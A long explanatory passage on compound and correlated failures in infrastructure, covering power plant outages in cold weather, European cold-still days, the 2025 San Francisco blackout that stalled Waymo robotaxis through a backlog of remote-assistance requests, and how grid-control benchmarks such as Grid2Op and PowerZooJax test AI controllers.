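Power plants offer some of the best evidence on dependence outside the weather itself, because North American plant owners must report their outages in detail. Planners have traditionally treated these outages as independent. They apply the share of time each plant was out of order over the past five years to every hour of the year ahead. *Electric Power Generator Reliability and Natural Gas Reliability* (Apt, Murphy and colleagues, 2019) illustrates the method with three plants that are out 10%, 20% and 5% of the time. The method gives a 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.1% chance that all three are out at once, whether on a mild afternoon or the coldest night of the decade.

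Researchers tested whether generating units fail independently by taking four years of records from about 8,500 units and shuffling blocks of each unit's history in time. Shuffling preserves how often each unit fails but removes any link between units, so it shows what total outages would look like if failures were independent. In most regions, the real record contained large simultaneous failures that the shuffled records could not explain. On 7 January 2014, during a cold spell known as the polar vortex, 22% of generating capacity was unavailable in PJM, the largest electricity market in the United States.

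A common cause can produce this pattern even if no plant affects any other. Suppose each plant has a 2% chance of being out on 99% of days and a 30% chance on the coldest 1%, and that failures are independent at any given temperature. Over the whole year, two plants are still out together 2.5 times as often as we would expect from multiplying their average outage rates, and three are out together 23 times as often. About 97% of the triple outages fall on the coldest 1% of days.

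Murphy, Sowell and Apt used 23 years of PJM data on 1,845 generators to build the model in *A time-dependent model of generator failures and recoveries captures correlated events*. In the model, each generator is either available or at least partly out of service, and its hourly chances of failing and recovering depend on temperature and total demand. They fitted these chances with logistic regression, a standard method for estimating the probability of a yes-or-no event. They excluded generators with too few failures, which left 1,111. Temperature significantly affected the chance of failure for 69% of these, and demand did for 64%.

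They then refitted the model on data up to 2015 and simulated outages for 2016 to 2018. The correlation between simulated and actual weekly outages was 0.67, compared with 0.11 for standard practice. Across the 18 years from 2000, the correlations were 0.47 for the model and 0.15 for standard practice. They report that standard practice would have left PJM with too little reserve in about ten events and too much most of the rest of the time. Every type of plant except nuclear did worse in very cold weather than standard practice assumes, and all of them did worse in very hot weather, and these are also the temperatures at which demand is highest.

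The model still underestimated some of the worst events. Its largest errors were for Hurricane Sandy in 2012, which was unrelated to temperature, and the polar vortex, when many gas plants ran out of fuel. The model treats plant failures as independent after accounting for temperature and demand, so it leaves out other causes that plants share, such as a pipeline. *Modeling Dependent Outages of Electric Power Plants* also reports strong evidence that outages in both Texas and the western United States depend on the fuel that plants share.

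Records of broken equipment also don't always show the cause. Apt and colleagues looked at about 6,200 plant failures caused by lack of gas between 2012 and 2017. Reported pipeline incidents explained only around 200 of them. They think most of the failures happened because other customers had a stronger claim on the gas. Even some plants with guaranteed supply contracts ran short.

Cold can also keep plants out of service for longer. In a presentation of its weather-dependent model, PJM (2023) describes a unit that fails more often in both extreme heat and extreme cold. The unit recovers more quickly in extreme heat but stays out of service in extreme cold. Outages therefore accumulate during a cold spell, because new ones begin before crews have fixed the old ones.

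Correlated failures affect how much capacity a grid needs. When Apt and colleagues added temperature-dependent failure rates to a planning model of PJM, the capacity needed for the same reliability rose by about 11 GW, or 6%. PJM has since begun simulating cold days using plant performance from historical days of similar temperature. This method includes the effects of whatever made plants fail together on those days, even if nobody has identified the cause, but it depends on the record containing days as bad as the ones planners fear.

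Mahmud and Dubey (2026) studied gas plants in New York State in *A multi-stage probabilistic framework to estimate gas-fired generator performance*. They measured cold with an index that adds up the degrees below freezing over the current hour and the previous 24, giving recent hours more weight. In moderate cold, the chance that a new weather-related failure would begin somewhere in the state in a given hour was about 1%. In the most extreme conditions on record, it was 24% (95% credible interval 14% to 36%). Over twelve hours of those extreme conditions, the chance of at least one new failure would be about 96%, compared with 11% over twelve hours of moderate cold.

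Demand mattered as well as cold. At one fairly high level of cold exposure, raising demand from 39% to 85% of the winter peak increased the hourly chance of a failure from 1% to 7%. Failures were also more severe in extreme conditions, when affected plants kept an average of 13% of their capacity.

### Cold, still days in Europe

Tedesco and colleagues used weather data for 1979 to 2021 to estimate how often cold and weak wind coincide in Europe, a combination that worries grid planners. Among days from November to March, they counted the 10% with the lowest minimum temperatures as cold and the 10% with the lowest maximum wind speeds as still. If cold and weak wind were independent, 1% of these winter days would be both cold and still, or about one day every three months.

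The researchers sorted winter days into four weather regimes, large-scale patterns of air pressure that typically persist for 6 to 10 days. In some regimes, high pressure over northern Europe or the North Atlantic blocks the usual mild westerly winds. The researchers used the month and the regime to estimate the separate chances of cold and still weather, then joined the two with a Gaussian copula.

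They estimated that during the negative phase of the North Atlantic Oscillation, one of these blocked patterns, Finland, Ireland and Lithuania average three cold, still days in January. France averages three in February, and parts of it have five or six. These numbers assume that the regime lasts the whole month, which would be unusual. They are also higher than the 1% figure partly because January and February are colder than November and March. Even so, three days in a month is about ten times what a calculation for the whole winter would give if it treated cold and still days as independent.

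Much of this coincidence comes from the month and the regime. Once Tedesco and colleagues accounted for both, the copula improved on an independent model only in parts of northern and central Europe, mainly in January and February. Testers can therefore account for much of the dependence with a well-chosen common cause, but they have to model the rest separately.

Cold days tended to be still on land but windy over the open sea. A planner who treats cold and still weather as independent would therefore underestimate the risk of both occurring together at wind farms on land, but might overestimate it at some offshore ones.

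The study is a limited guide to emergencies because it uses wind speeds at 10 metres above the ground, while turbine hubs are usually at 80 to 120 metres and developers pick windy sites. It also defines extremes as one day in ten. The Gaussian copula has no tail dependence, so extending these results to one day in a thousand could make the worst combinations look rarer than they are.

### Why the estimates are uncertain

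Analysts have few joint extremes to count, even in long records. Over thirty years of daily records, or about 11,000 days, the Gaussian copula in the comparison above predicts 0.6 days with both extremes at the 99.9% level, and the Student-t copula predicts 2.9. A record with one such day is compatible with either, although the risk is almost five times higher under the Student-t copula. At the 99% level, the predictions are 14 and 32 days, which are easier to tell apart. But extreme days come in spells, so 14 days might represent only four or five separate cold waves, and the analyst still has to assume that the pattern holds at more extreme levels.

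Bevacqua, Suarez-Gutierrez and colleagues (2023), in *Advancing research on compound weather and climate events*, used a climate model to measure how much chance affects estimates of compound extremes from short records. They ran 100 simulations of the years 1950 to 1980 that differed only in their starting conditions, for a total of 3,100 years of weather from the same climate. A researcher with only one of these 31-year simulations could have concluded that hot and dry seasons coincide in 2% of years in southern Asia, or in 6%, depending on which simulation it was. For droughts lasting several years in central North America, the highest estimate was 12 times the lowest.

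In the same study, the relative uncertainty in the frequency of hot, dry seasons was 2.4 with 31 years of data, compared with 1.1 for hot seasons alone. Reducing the uncertainty for hot, dry seasons to 1.1 would take 132 years of data. The uncertainty was largest where heat and drought were only weakly linked, because they coincided less often there.

Large sets of climate simulations can make up for short weather records, provided the climate model correctly represents how the extremes depend on each other. There is no similar source of extra data on equipment failures. Mahmud and Dubey found only 153 weather-related gas plant failures in New York between 2013 and 2022, and had to use statewide temperatures because the data did not identify the plants. They also think they missed some failures, since plant owners don't always record that cold was the cause.

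Older data can help only if the past resembles the present, and in a warming climate it may not. Chun and colleagues warn that climate change undermines the usual assumption that statistics stay constant. The links between extremes can change as well as the extremes themselves. Zscheischler and Seneviratne expect the correlation between heat and drought to strengthen if warming continues unchecked. Power systems also change, often faster than the climate. Outage records from before 2021 are a poor guide to how Texas power plants will behave now that winter protection is compulsory.

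The number of dependences also grows quickly as a tester adds stressors. Three stressors form 3 pairs, ten form 45 and twenty form 190. Even knowing exactly how often each pair coincides would not determine how often larger groups do. Suppose three stressors each occur on 1% of days and every pair coincides on 0.3% of days. All three could then coincide on 0.3% of days or never. Even if each stressor is simply present or absent, an analyst needs 1,023 separate probabilities to describe ten stressors completely and more than a million to describe twenty.

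A Gaussian copula works out the odds of every larger combination from the pairwise correlations. That makes the problem manageable, but the estimated frequency of a triple or quadruple coincidence then comes from the choice of copula, which there is rarely enough data to check.

### Starting from one extreme

A partial solution to these problems is to start from one extreme event and ask what usually accompanies it. *Estimating Concurrent Climate Extremes* (Huang, Monahan and Zwiers, 2021) developed a version of this conditional approach for heavy rain and strong wind. One use is in Canada's building code, which requires an estimate of wind pressure during heavy rain so that designers can keep water from getting behind a building's outer walls.

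A year's highest rainfall and highest wind speed usually fall on different days, so the more obvious method of pairing these annual maxima would mostly produce combinations that never occurred. At one location on the Pacific Northwest coast, the two fell on the same day in only 9 of 100 simulated years.

Huang and colleagues instead work in two steps:

1. They estimate how extreme the rainfall can get, using the wettest day of each season. For the maximum of a single variable, statistical theory supplies a standard family of curves, the generalised extreme value distribution.
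2. They take the wind speed on those same days and estimate how its distribution changes as the rainfall becomes more extreme.

No comparable theory determines which curve to use in the second step, so they tried two methods, one based on a neural network and the other on a model designed for conditional extremes.

The opening calculation used the same logic, starting with the probability of cold, then of fuel shortages on cold days, then of lost data links on days with both. This approach lets an analyst estimate each factor from whatever data exist for it. Temperature records may go back a century, even if detailed outage records cover only a decade. Mahmud and Dubey similarly estimated the chance of a failure, then how much capacity it removes, then how long it lasts, because a single model of all three would have needed far more data.

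The later factors still rest on the fewest observations, and their errors multiply. If the 30% in the opening example could be anywhere from 15% to 45%, and the 50% anywhere from 25% to 75%, then the emergency could occur on anywhere from 0.04% to 0.34% of days, a ninefold range. That range is too wide to predict precisely how often the emergency will happen. But even its lower end is 375 times the figure that assumes independence, which is enough to show that the combination belongs in a test suite.

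The result can also depend on which variable the analysis starts from. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that starting from extreme wind and looking at the rain may give a different answer from starting with the rain. In some cases the order is clear, as when cold causes fuel shortages. In others, a tester would have to repeat the analysis from several starting points, because one that always begins with extreme cold would include the polar vortex but leave out Hurricane Sandy.

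## How the San Francisco blackout of 2025 stalled a robotaxi fleet

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and robotaxis run by Waymo, a subsidiary of Alphabet, stopped at junctions and in traffic lanes. An AI controller drove every car, whereas human operators had run the Texas grid in 2021. The controller could usually take a car across a junction where the traffic signals had gone dark, but it sometimes sent staff a confirmation request first. That evening, the requests arrived faster than Waymo's staff could answer them.

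### What happened on 20 December

Most of the reliable figures come from two filings to the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates robotaxi services. Waymo (2026) answered the commission's questions in January. The city replied two weeks later in *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (SFMTA, 2026), which the agency wrote on behalf of the fire, police and emergency management departments as well.

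| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:00 p.m. | The first traffic signals go dark. |
| 2:18 p.m. | Dispatchers send firefighters to the substation. A Waymo car is blocking traffic there, and the crew has to move it. |
| About 3 p.m. | Waymo starts recalling some cars because its own facilities have lost power. |
| About 5 p.m. | Requests for confirmation rise far above normal, and answers slow down. |
| 5:14 p.m. | An ambulance sets out and meets a disabled Waymo car. It arrives 40 minutes late. |
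| 5:32 p.m. | Firefighters set out for a burning building. A Waymo car blocks one of the units, and at 5:53 a dispatcher is still on hold with the company. |
| 5:55 p.m. | Waymo suspends its service and begins parking or recalling the fleet. |
| 6 to 8 p.m. | The city receives more reports of robotaxi problems than at any other time that day. |

The blackout caused several stressors at once. It put out the traffic signals, which slowed all traffic, and increased demand for emergency services. The city's 911 operators took 3,978 calls, about 40% more than on an average day, and the fire department's calls rose by 58%, partly because people were stuck in lifts. Most of the extra 911 calls were unrelated to robotaxis.

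According to Waymo's filing, its software treats a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. In some cases the software also asks a remote assistant to confirm that it is safe to go, and the car waits for the answer. Waymo acknowledges that some cars waited at dark junctions and added to the congestion. It did not explain in the filing why the requests surged only at about 5 p.m., five hours after the first signals failed.

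The role of the mobile network is less certain. Soon after the event, Smith speculated in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that the power cut might have disabled wireless communications and cut the cars off from their assistants. He also suggested that the cars might have rejected the assistants' advice, or that Waymo might have managed the queue of requests badly. Waymo later confirmed a backlog but did not mention a loss of communications. A complete and lasting loss seems unlikely, because most of the stopped cars eventually drove on by themselves, but there may have been local gaps in coverage.

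### Counting the stops

Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars spent some time in the blackout area. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in which, by the commission's definition, the car could not proceed without outside help. That is about two stops per car on average, although some cars may have stopped many times and others not at all. Some accounts, including KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) and a hearing summary by SFCTA, the county transportation authority, mistakenly report the stops as more than 1,500 stalled cars.

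After more than 96% of the stops, the car drove on autonomously. Someone retrieved the car after the remaining stops, of which there were at most 64. A Waymo spokesperson told KQED that the company's own crews or tow trucks had done this 62 times and first responders twice, but the city has records of at least four incidents in which first responders moved a car.

The total of 1,593 is an imperfect measure of the disruption. Waymo points out that it includes stops caused by ordinary congestion and other drivers. It also leaves out every stop shorter than two minutes. The San Francisco Taxi Workers Alliance (2026), whose members compete with robotaxis, objects that stalls much shorter than that can cause long tailbacks when the signals are out. The alliance also notes that Waymo has not disclosed how many requests the cars sent, how long the answers took or how many cars stalled at junctions.

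The city's transport agency, SFMTA, identified 42 robotaxi incidents between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. In seven of the 42, Waymo cars blocked public transport, in one case for 41 minutes. The agency thinks these figures are far too low because its staff were too busy to write everything down.

Emergency dispatchers had trouble reaching the company as well. They called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times, for a total of two hours and 36 minutes, and spent most of that time on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. According to SFCTA, Waymo later said that the surge in requests from cars had also delayed answers on the hotline.

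### How a queue of requests builds up

The missing figures make it impossible to reconstruct the real queue, but an example with invented numbers shows how one could form. Suppose that 800 robotaxis share c = 20 remote assistants and that each request takes an assistant s = 0.5 minutes. Working without a break, the assistants can answer

c / s = 20 / 0.5 = 40 requests per minute.

On an ordinary day, each car sends one request every 100 minutes, so requests arrive at a rate of r = 8 per minute and the assistants are busy a fifth of the time. When the power fails across the whole service area, each moving car sends a request every 10 minutes, and r jumps to 80 per minute. This is above c/s = 40 per minute, so a backlog forms and at first grows by 80 − 40 = 40 cars per minute.

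The backlog's growth slows because a waiting car sends no new requests. If W cars are waiting, including those whose requests an assistant is handling, the 800 − W cars still moving send a total of (800 − W) / 10 requests per minute. The backlog levels off when that rate falls to 40 per minute, at W = 400.

| Minutes since the power failed | Requests per minute | Cars waiting | Backlog if requests had stayed at 80 per minute |
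|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 64 | 157 | 200 |
| 10 | 55 | 253 | 400 |
| 20 | 45 | 346 | 800 |
| 60 | 40 | 399 | 2,400, three times the fleet |

After an hour, half the fleet has stopped. Cars wait an average of 400 / 40 = 10 minutes for a response to a request that takes half a minute to handle.

The number of assistants determines how many cars can keep moving. If the company doubled its fleet to 1,600 cars without hiring more assistants, 400 cars would still be moving and 1,200 would each be waiting half an hour. A smaller blackout might cause no trouble. If 200 of the original 800 cars were in the dark area, requests would arrive at 26 per minute, and the assistants would keep up. This fits Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, which says that the confirmation procedure dated from the company's early deployment and had worked in smaller outages.

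Real traffic could make the queue worse. Smith noticed in images from the blackout that some robotaxis were blocking others, so a car might receive an answer and still be unable to move. Assistants might then have to release the cars in a particular order, which is difficult if the system treats each car separately. The situation at a junction can also change while a car waits, so that it has to send another request. However, the example assumes a fixed number of assistants, and Waymo says it can add more when demand rises.

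### Why 7,000 successful crossings could not reveal the problem

Waymo reported that its cars successfully crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. This is good evidence that the software can handle a dark junction, but it reveals little about the queue of requests for help, because a car that waits ten minutes and then crosses safely still counts. In the invented example, the assistants go on answering 40 requests a minute after half the fleet has stopped. If each answer leads to a safe crossing, the cars complete 7,200 crossings in three hours.

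Testing the same number of crossings before the blackout would not have exposed the problem either. If Waymo had sent one car at a time through 7,000 dark junctions, requests would never have come close to the assistants' capacity, and every answer would have arrived quickly. If the crossings were independent, 7,000 successes in a row would show with 95% confidence that fewer than about one crossing in 2,300 fails. But crossings are not independent when many cars need help from the same assistants at once. Grid planners made a similar mistake when they estimated the risk of simultaneous outages from each power plant's own record.

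Engineers could have found the problem in advance only by simulating the fleet and the assistants together and increasing the number of dark signals until the assistants could no longer keep up with the queue. Tests that score one controller at a time leave out this queue, however many dark signals they include.

### Does a safe fallback make such tests unnecessary?

Nobody can test every combination of stressors, so engineers often rely on a fallback. If the controller detects a situation it can't handle, it gets help or stops safely, even if it has never encountered that combination before. Testers can therefore concentrate on whether the controller detects these situations and whether the fallback works.

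Under SAE J3016, the standard that defines the levels of driving automation, a level 4 car must be able to drive within its limits without a person ready to take over. If it can't continue, it must reach a "minimal risk condition", for example by parking at the side of the road.

On 20 December, the first half of the argument held up fairly well. Cars that were unsure about a junction generally asked for help and waited, although the Taxi Workers Alliance cites online reports of others driving through dark junctions without stopping. The second half failed because the blackout overloaded the fallback too. It made hundreds of cars more likely to need an assistant on the same evening. It also slowed the traffic that retrieval crews had to drive through, cut power to Waymo's own facilities and gave firefighters more urgent work than moving robotaxis.

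Stopping is also less safe for a fleet than for a single car, because dozens of cars waiting at junctions can block ambulances, buses and each other. Smith argues that stopping in a live traffic lane, where a human driver would not, shouldn't count as a minimal risk condition. He thinks a car that does so while it waits for remote help might belong at level 3, where the system depends on a human to be ready to take over.

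So a fallback can replace tests of every combination only if the fallback still works during the emergency. Checking that takes much less work than simulating every possible storm, blackout and street festival. A company can test what happens when most of its cars need help at once, the mobile network is patchy and its crews are stuck in traffic. It can also give each car a fallback that requires no assistant, such as pulling over before it reaches the blacked-out area, though this requires enough free kerb space for all the cars.

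Before the blackout, Smith and his colleague Matt Wansley had called for emergency planning that covered lost communications and overwhelmed remote assistants and retrieval crews. According to SFMTA, dispatchers had already struggled to reach Waymo during an emergency on 8 June 2025. They made five calls totaling 38 minutes, and Waymo did not deal with the problem until the mayor sent a text message.

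### Waymo's changes and its critics

Waymo blames the gridlock mainly on the size of the blackout and the number of dark signals. In its filing, it argued that the event raised no safety or reliability issues for the commission to address in its new rules. It also described two changes to its system. An alert now warns staff when requests about dark signals surge, and staff can mark a region as blacked out so the cars there have more context and send fewer requests.

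In the queue, marking a region lowers r and adding assistants raises c. The alert lets Waymo take cars off the road before the backlog builds up, but it has to work quickly. In the invented example, more than 250 cars are waiting after ten minutes. On 20 December, Waymo suspended its service about 55 minutes after the surge began.

With fewer requests, the software also makes more decisions without a human check. Waymo introduced the checks as a precaution, so it needs to show that the cars are just as safe at dark junctions without them. Its 7,000 crossings are only partial evidence, because an assistant had confirmed some of them.

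In March 2026, a committee of the city's Board of Supervisors questioned Waymo, which apologised for the disruption and took responsibility for "the communication gaps that occurred that evening". KQED reported that Waymo had 70 remote operators for about 3,000 cars across the country, or one for every 43 cars. A shared national team can help when only one city has trouble, but the 829 cars in the blackout area would have been more than a quarter of that fleet. Waymo would not say how many staff it had added for surges or how long its cars had blocked traffic. Supervisor Myrna Melgar said afterwards that Waymo's support was adequate "for the day-to-day" but not for a disaster.

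Other critics want regulators to intervene. Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) cites Missy Cummings of George Mason University, who said the outage showed a need to regulate remote assistance. The city asked the state to require emergency plans that become more demanding as a fleet grows, and to have companies rehearse them with public agencies. The Taxi Workers Alliance wants a limit on the number of robotaxis. It has a commercial interest in such a limit, but the queue example gives the proposal some support, since adding cars without adding assistants lengthens the wait.

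### New rules for emergencies

The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 1777* (2024) passed more than a year before the blackout but did not take effect until 1 July 2026. It requires robotaxi companies to answer emergency officials' calls within 30 seconds, and the person who answers must be able to immobilise a car or have it moved. Officials can also order robotaxis to avoid an area, and the company then has two minutes to pass the order on to its fleet. The California Department of Motor Vehicles can also limit a company's fleet size or the weather in which its cars operate, under rules announced in its *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026).

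A dispatcher who spent 53 minutes on one call would benefit from the 30-second rule. But the law sets no limit on how long a car may wait for a remote assistant, and those waits caused the backlog. A company could answer every call from the fire department on time and still have hundreds of cars stopped at intersections.

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the federal vehicle safety regulator, wrote to developers on 8 July about a pattern of driverless cars getting in the way of first responders. Holland & Knight (2026), a law firm, reports that the agency called this a "functional insufficiency" rather than a rare edge case.

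Later that month Kevin Mullin, a congressman from the San Francisco area, announced the U.S. House of Representatives' *AV Emergency Response Coordination Act* (2026). The bill would extend the 30-second hotline rule nationwide and give cars two minutes to comply with an order to avoid an area. Companies would also have to explain how responders can work with them during natural disasters and "major infrastructure failures". Like the California law, the bill sets no limit on the wait for remote assistance, and it does not require a whole-fleet test. It was in committee after its introduction in August, according to PolicySoup's *H.R. 10033 (119th)* (2026).

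KQED's *'Waymo' Coordination Needed* (2026) reports that San Francisco's mayor, Daniel Lurie, has asked the state to make companies prove that their cars are ready for large crowds and unusual traffic patterns.

### Whether later stoppages had the same cause

Waymo cars caused further trouble in 2026, but only some of it resembled the blackout.

| Event | What went wrong | Evidence of an overloaded fallback |
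|---|---|---|
| Blackout, 20 December 2025 | Cars waited for confirmation at dark signals | Strong: Waymo reported a backlog, and dispatchers spent long periods on hold |
| Fireworks, 4 July 2026 | Heavy traffic trapped dozens of cars, and some batteries ran out | Suggestive: people lost phone service, and an expert pointed to the small number of assistants |
| Freeway incidents, autumn 2026 | Cars drove into a closed construction zone | None |
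| Flooding, 18 November 2026 | Cars could not get through flooded streets | Weak: one passenger could not reach support |

The fireworks came three days after the 30-second rule took effect. Crowds were leaving the Presidio, a large park beside the Golden Gate Bridge, and the bridge was closed. ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026) quotes Phil Koopman, an expert on autonomous vehicles, as saying that a few dozen assistants could not free 100 cars at once. The queue example describes the same problem, but Waymo blamed extreme congestion, and it is unclear whether its assistants were overloaded. Cars also ran out of charge, a new problem that turned a delay into a breakdown, so a realistic test would need to run for hours and track each car's charge.

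In November the state banned Waymo from freeways. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that three of the company's cars had entered a construction closure despite earlier corrective measures. This suggests a fault in how individual cars handle construction zones, which ordinary single-car tests could reveal.

Flooding a week later affected many cars on the same morning, as the blackout had, but each car also faced an obstacle it could not get past. *Waymo Blocks Traffic on Flooded Oak Street* (Barmann, 2026) describes a passenger whose car pulled over about ten times in an hour and a half. The passenger could no longer reach customer support and guessed that too many people were calling. Passenger support is separate from the assistants who help the cars, so this is only weak evidence that the assistants had a backlog like the one during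 the blackout.

Waymo seems to have reacted faster. It said it had followed the forecast and reduced its fleet beforehand, and it paused the service at about 11 a.m., according to The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026* (2026). Videos from Oak Street and elsewhere show cars already stuck at about 10:20. St. Clair (2026) reports in *SF mayor says Waymo agrees to pause service Monday ahead of storm* that the company agreed to stop its San Francisco service before the next storm, five days later. Pausing service in advance is an effective fallback for emergencies that can be forecast, but the fleet would still be on the road when a substation fire or an earthquake struck.

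## What existing benchmarks for AI controllers test and leave out

A benchmark is a public test suite for comparing controllers. Several benchmarks cover power grid control. Most of them disturb one thing at a time, give the controller accurate readings and report an average score. Some runs contain several stressors at once, usually by chance, and controllers have tended to fail in those runs.

### Grid2Op and its contests

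Much of this work uses Grid2Op, a free simulator from RTE, the company that operates France's transmission grid. It advances in five-minute steps. At each step, the controller receives the state of the whole network and chooses an action, and the simulator calculates the power flow through each line. Switching lines or rearranging the connections inside a substation costs almost nothing, while changing the output of power plants is expensive. If a line stays overloaded for about 15 minutes, the simulator disconnects it, so a controller's mistakes can start a cascade.

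RTE and its partners used Grid2Op for a series of contests called Learning to Run a Power Network, in which a run ends as soon as any customers lose power. A re-enactment of the Texas emergency would end at 1:20 a.m. on 15 February 2021, when ERCOT ordered its first load shedding. The contests measure how well a controller prevents a blackout, but not how well it limits one.

The first contest, in 2019, used a network of 14 substations and rewarded controllers for keeping spare capacity on the lines (*Learning to run a power network challenge for training topology controllers*, 2019). A larger contest followed in 2020, with more than 300 participants and two tracks. On the robustness track, an automated opponent disconnected one of the most heavily loaded lines about once a day. On the adaptability track, the share of renewable power changed instead, and controllers faced energy mixes they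 had not trained on. Marot, Donnot and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to run a Power Network Challenge*, say that separating the two problems made each one clearer and more workable for participants. Because of this separation, the contest never deliberately combined line disconnections with unfamiliar energy mixes.

Each controller had to run 24 weeks, two from each month of the year. For each week, it scored −100 for an immediate blackout, 0 for matching a controller that never acts, and 80 for reaching the end, with up to 20 more for cutting costs. Its final score was the average over all 24 weeks. A team from Baidu, the Chinese internet company, won the robustness track with 59.26.

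Nine weeks on that track remained unfinished, almost all in winter, when higher demand puts more load on the lines. The seven unfinished weeks on the adaptability track were among those with the most renewable power.

The 2021 contest made the opponent less predictable. *Learning to run a power network with trust* (Marot, Donnot and colleagues, 2021) describes attacks that came at random times, lasted two to eight hours and were more likely to hit heavily loaded lines. The organisers still allowed only one line to be attacked at a time, because they thought a more aggressive opponent could make the contest unrealistic and discourage people from entering. The two best controllers each completed 16 of the 24 weeks. There were seven weeks that neither completed, and all seven are labelled as falling between November and February.

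These winter failures look like small compound emergencies, in which a line fails while demand is high. They arose by chance, since the opponent attacked at the same average rate all year. The average score also doesn't show them. The winner had an operating score of 59.8 even though it blacked out the grid in a third of the weeks.

The 2021 contest also tested a fallback, in which controllers could send an alarm to a simulated human operator. The operator had enough attention for at most three alarms in quick succession. An alarm was valid only if it came between 10 minutes and an hour before a blackout, and a blackout without a valid alarm carried a 200-point penalty. The best controller gave a valid alarm before five of its eight blackouts. Limited attention was also the problem in San Francisco, where hundreds of cars competed for the same assistants, but the contest gave each controller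 its own operator.

A controller that does well against one stressor may do badly against another. *Adversarial Training for a Continuous Robustness Control Problem in Power Systems* (2020) tested a strong controller from an earlier contest, which had no line attacks, against an opponent that attacks lines. The controller's score dropped sharply, while controllers that had trained with an opponent lost only a little.

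For the 2022 contest, RTE moved to a grid with 118 substations, seven batteries and almost no fossil fuel. The score combined the costs of energy lost in the lines, the controller's actions and any blackout. Serré, Boguslawski and colleagues (2022), in *Reinforcement learning for Energies of the future and carbon neutrality*, calculate the cost of a blackout by multiplying the electricity that the controller still had to supply by the market price. This formula makes a blackout on the first day of a week cost far more than one on the last day, and it does not account for whether customers lose their heating in a hard freeze. The organisers repeated the contest in 2023. According to *Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the winner combined an optimisation program with the "curriculum agent", an existing reinforcement-learning controller.

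### RL2Grid

The contests used different data and rules each year, which made their results hard to compare. In *RL2Grid*, Marchesini, Donnot and colleagues (2025) worked with grid operators to turn Grid2Op into 39 standard tasks. Each run lasts a month, and the main score is the survival rate, the fraction of the month that passes before the grid fails. Some tasks include planned maintenance, with advance notice to the controller, as well as sudden line losses without warning.

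The table shows results for PPO, a widely used reinforcement-learning algorithm, choosing from the 50 most promising switching actions. The last column gives PPO's best result with simple rules added, such as leaving the grid alone while every line is below 95% of its limit.

| Grid | Disturbances | Survival rate, PPO alone | Survival rate, PPO with rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 substations | Maintenance | 0.74 | 0.99 |
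| 36 substations | Maintenance and line losses | 0.06 | 0.29 |
| 118 substations | Maintenance | 0.07 | 0.18 |
| 118 substations, with batteries | Maintenance and line losses | 0.04 | 0.28 |

A survival rate of 0.29 means that the grid failed after about eight days. The results come from standard algorithms given at most 48 hours of computing, so better controllers may exist. But as long as controllers fail this early on the larger grids, the benchmark is of little use for testing how they would handle rarer events.

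The results also don't show how much harder maintenance and line losses are to handle together than separately. On the largest grid, PPO with rules survived longer with both disturbances than with maintenance alone, but the two versions of that grid also differ in their batteries and number of loads. To isolate the effect of combining the disturbances, a tester would have to run the same grid with neither, with each one alone, and with both.

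Marchesini and colleagues acknowledge that their data are synthetic. They also think that random line losses are a poor substitute for the N-1 criterion, and that future benchmarks should check the failure of each component in turn or use an opponent designed for the controller under test.

*Robust Defense Against Extreme Grid Events Using Dual-Policy Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024) uses an opponent that can disconnect heavily loaded lines at every step, to imitate a natural disaster as it develops. This produces many failures in close succession, but the opponent can only disconnect lines. A real storm or freeze might also raise demand and disable power plants.

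### PowerZooJax

*PowerZooJax* (Pan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) is a broader and much faster benchmark that runs entirely on graphics processors. Its five tasks range from scheduling the power plants of a large grid to running a data centre's microgrid. Most tasks include stress tests, which change the conditions after training.

| Task | Stress tests, each run separately | Results under stress |
|---|---|---|
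| Five power companies bid in a market | Demand 10% higher; wind output 5% lower | Reported |
| One operator schedules 54 power plants | Demand 15% higher; line limits cut to 85% | Reported |
| One operator manages six flexible loads on a local grid | None | None |
| Twelve batteries, solar inverters and flexible loads share a local grid | Higher demand; doubled solar capacity; narrower voltage limits | Reported |
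| One operator runs a data-centre microgrid | Cooling stress; less renewable power; a different workload; a sudden workload; tighter deadlines; reduced backup generation | Not reported |

No stress test combines two of these changes.

The power plant task gives the clearest results. The controllers trained on British data from April to December 2025, and the test used January to March 2026. The test therefore covers a season that the controllers had not seen, but only one winter. The table gives the percentage of half-hour steps in which at least one line was overloaded.

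| Controller | Cost per ordinary day | Ordinary conditions | Demand 15% higher | Line limits at 85% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, trained only to cut costs | £1.58 million | 35.5% | 41.2% | 49.3% |
| Simple rule: cheapest plants first | £2.89 million | 12.4% | 16.8% | 33.7% |
| PPO, with penalties for violations | £3.50 million | 5.9% | 8.9% | 15.6% |
| Simple rule: every plant on | £4.34 million | 3.5% | 7.5% | 5.0% |

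The cheapest controller was also the least safe. It overloaded lines in more than a third of all steps even on ordinary days, so a benchmark that scored only cost would have ranked it first. Higher demand was harder than lower line limits for the rule that keeps every plant on, but the reverse was true for the other three controllers, so neither stress test can replace the other.

Nor do the separate results reveal what would happen if both changes came together, as they might in a heatwave, when people use more air conditioning and hot lines can carry less power. Consider a line running at 80% of its limit, and assume that its flow rises in proportion to demand:

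- With 15% more demand, it runs at 0.80 × 1.15 = 92% of its limit.
- With the limit cut to 85%, it runs at 0.80 / 0.85 = 94%.
- With both changes, it runs at 0.80 × 1.15 / 0.85 = 108%.

A line can pass each stress test separately but fail when both stresses occur together. For PPO with penalties, adding the increases from the two separate tests would predict overloads in about 18.6% of steps, but the true figure would be higher if many lines fail this way.

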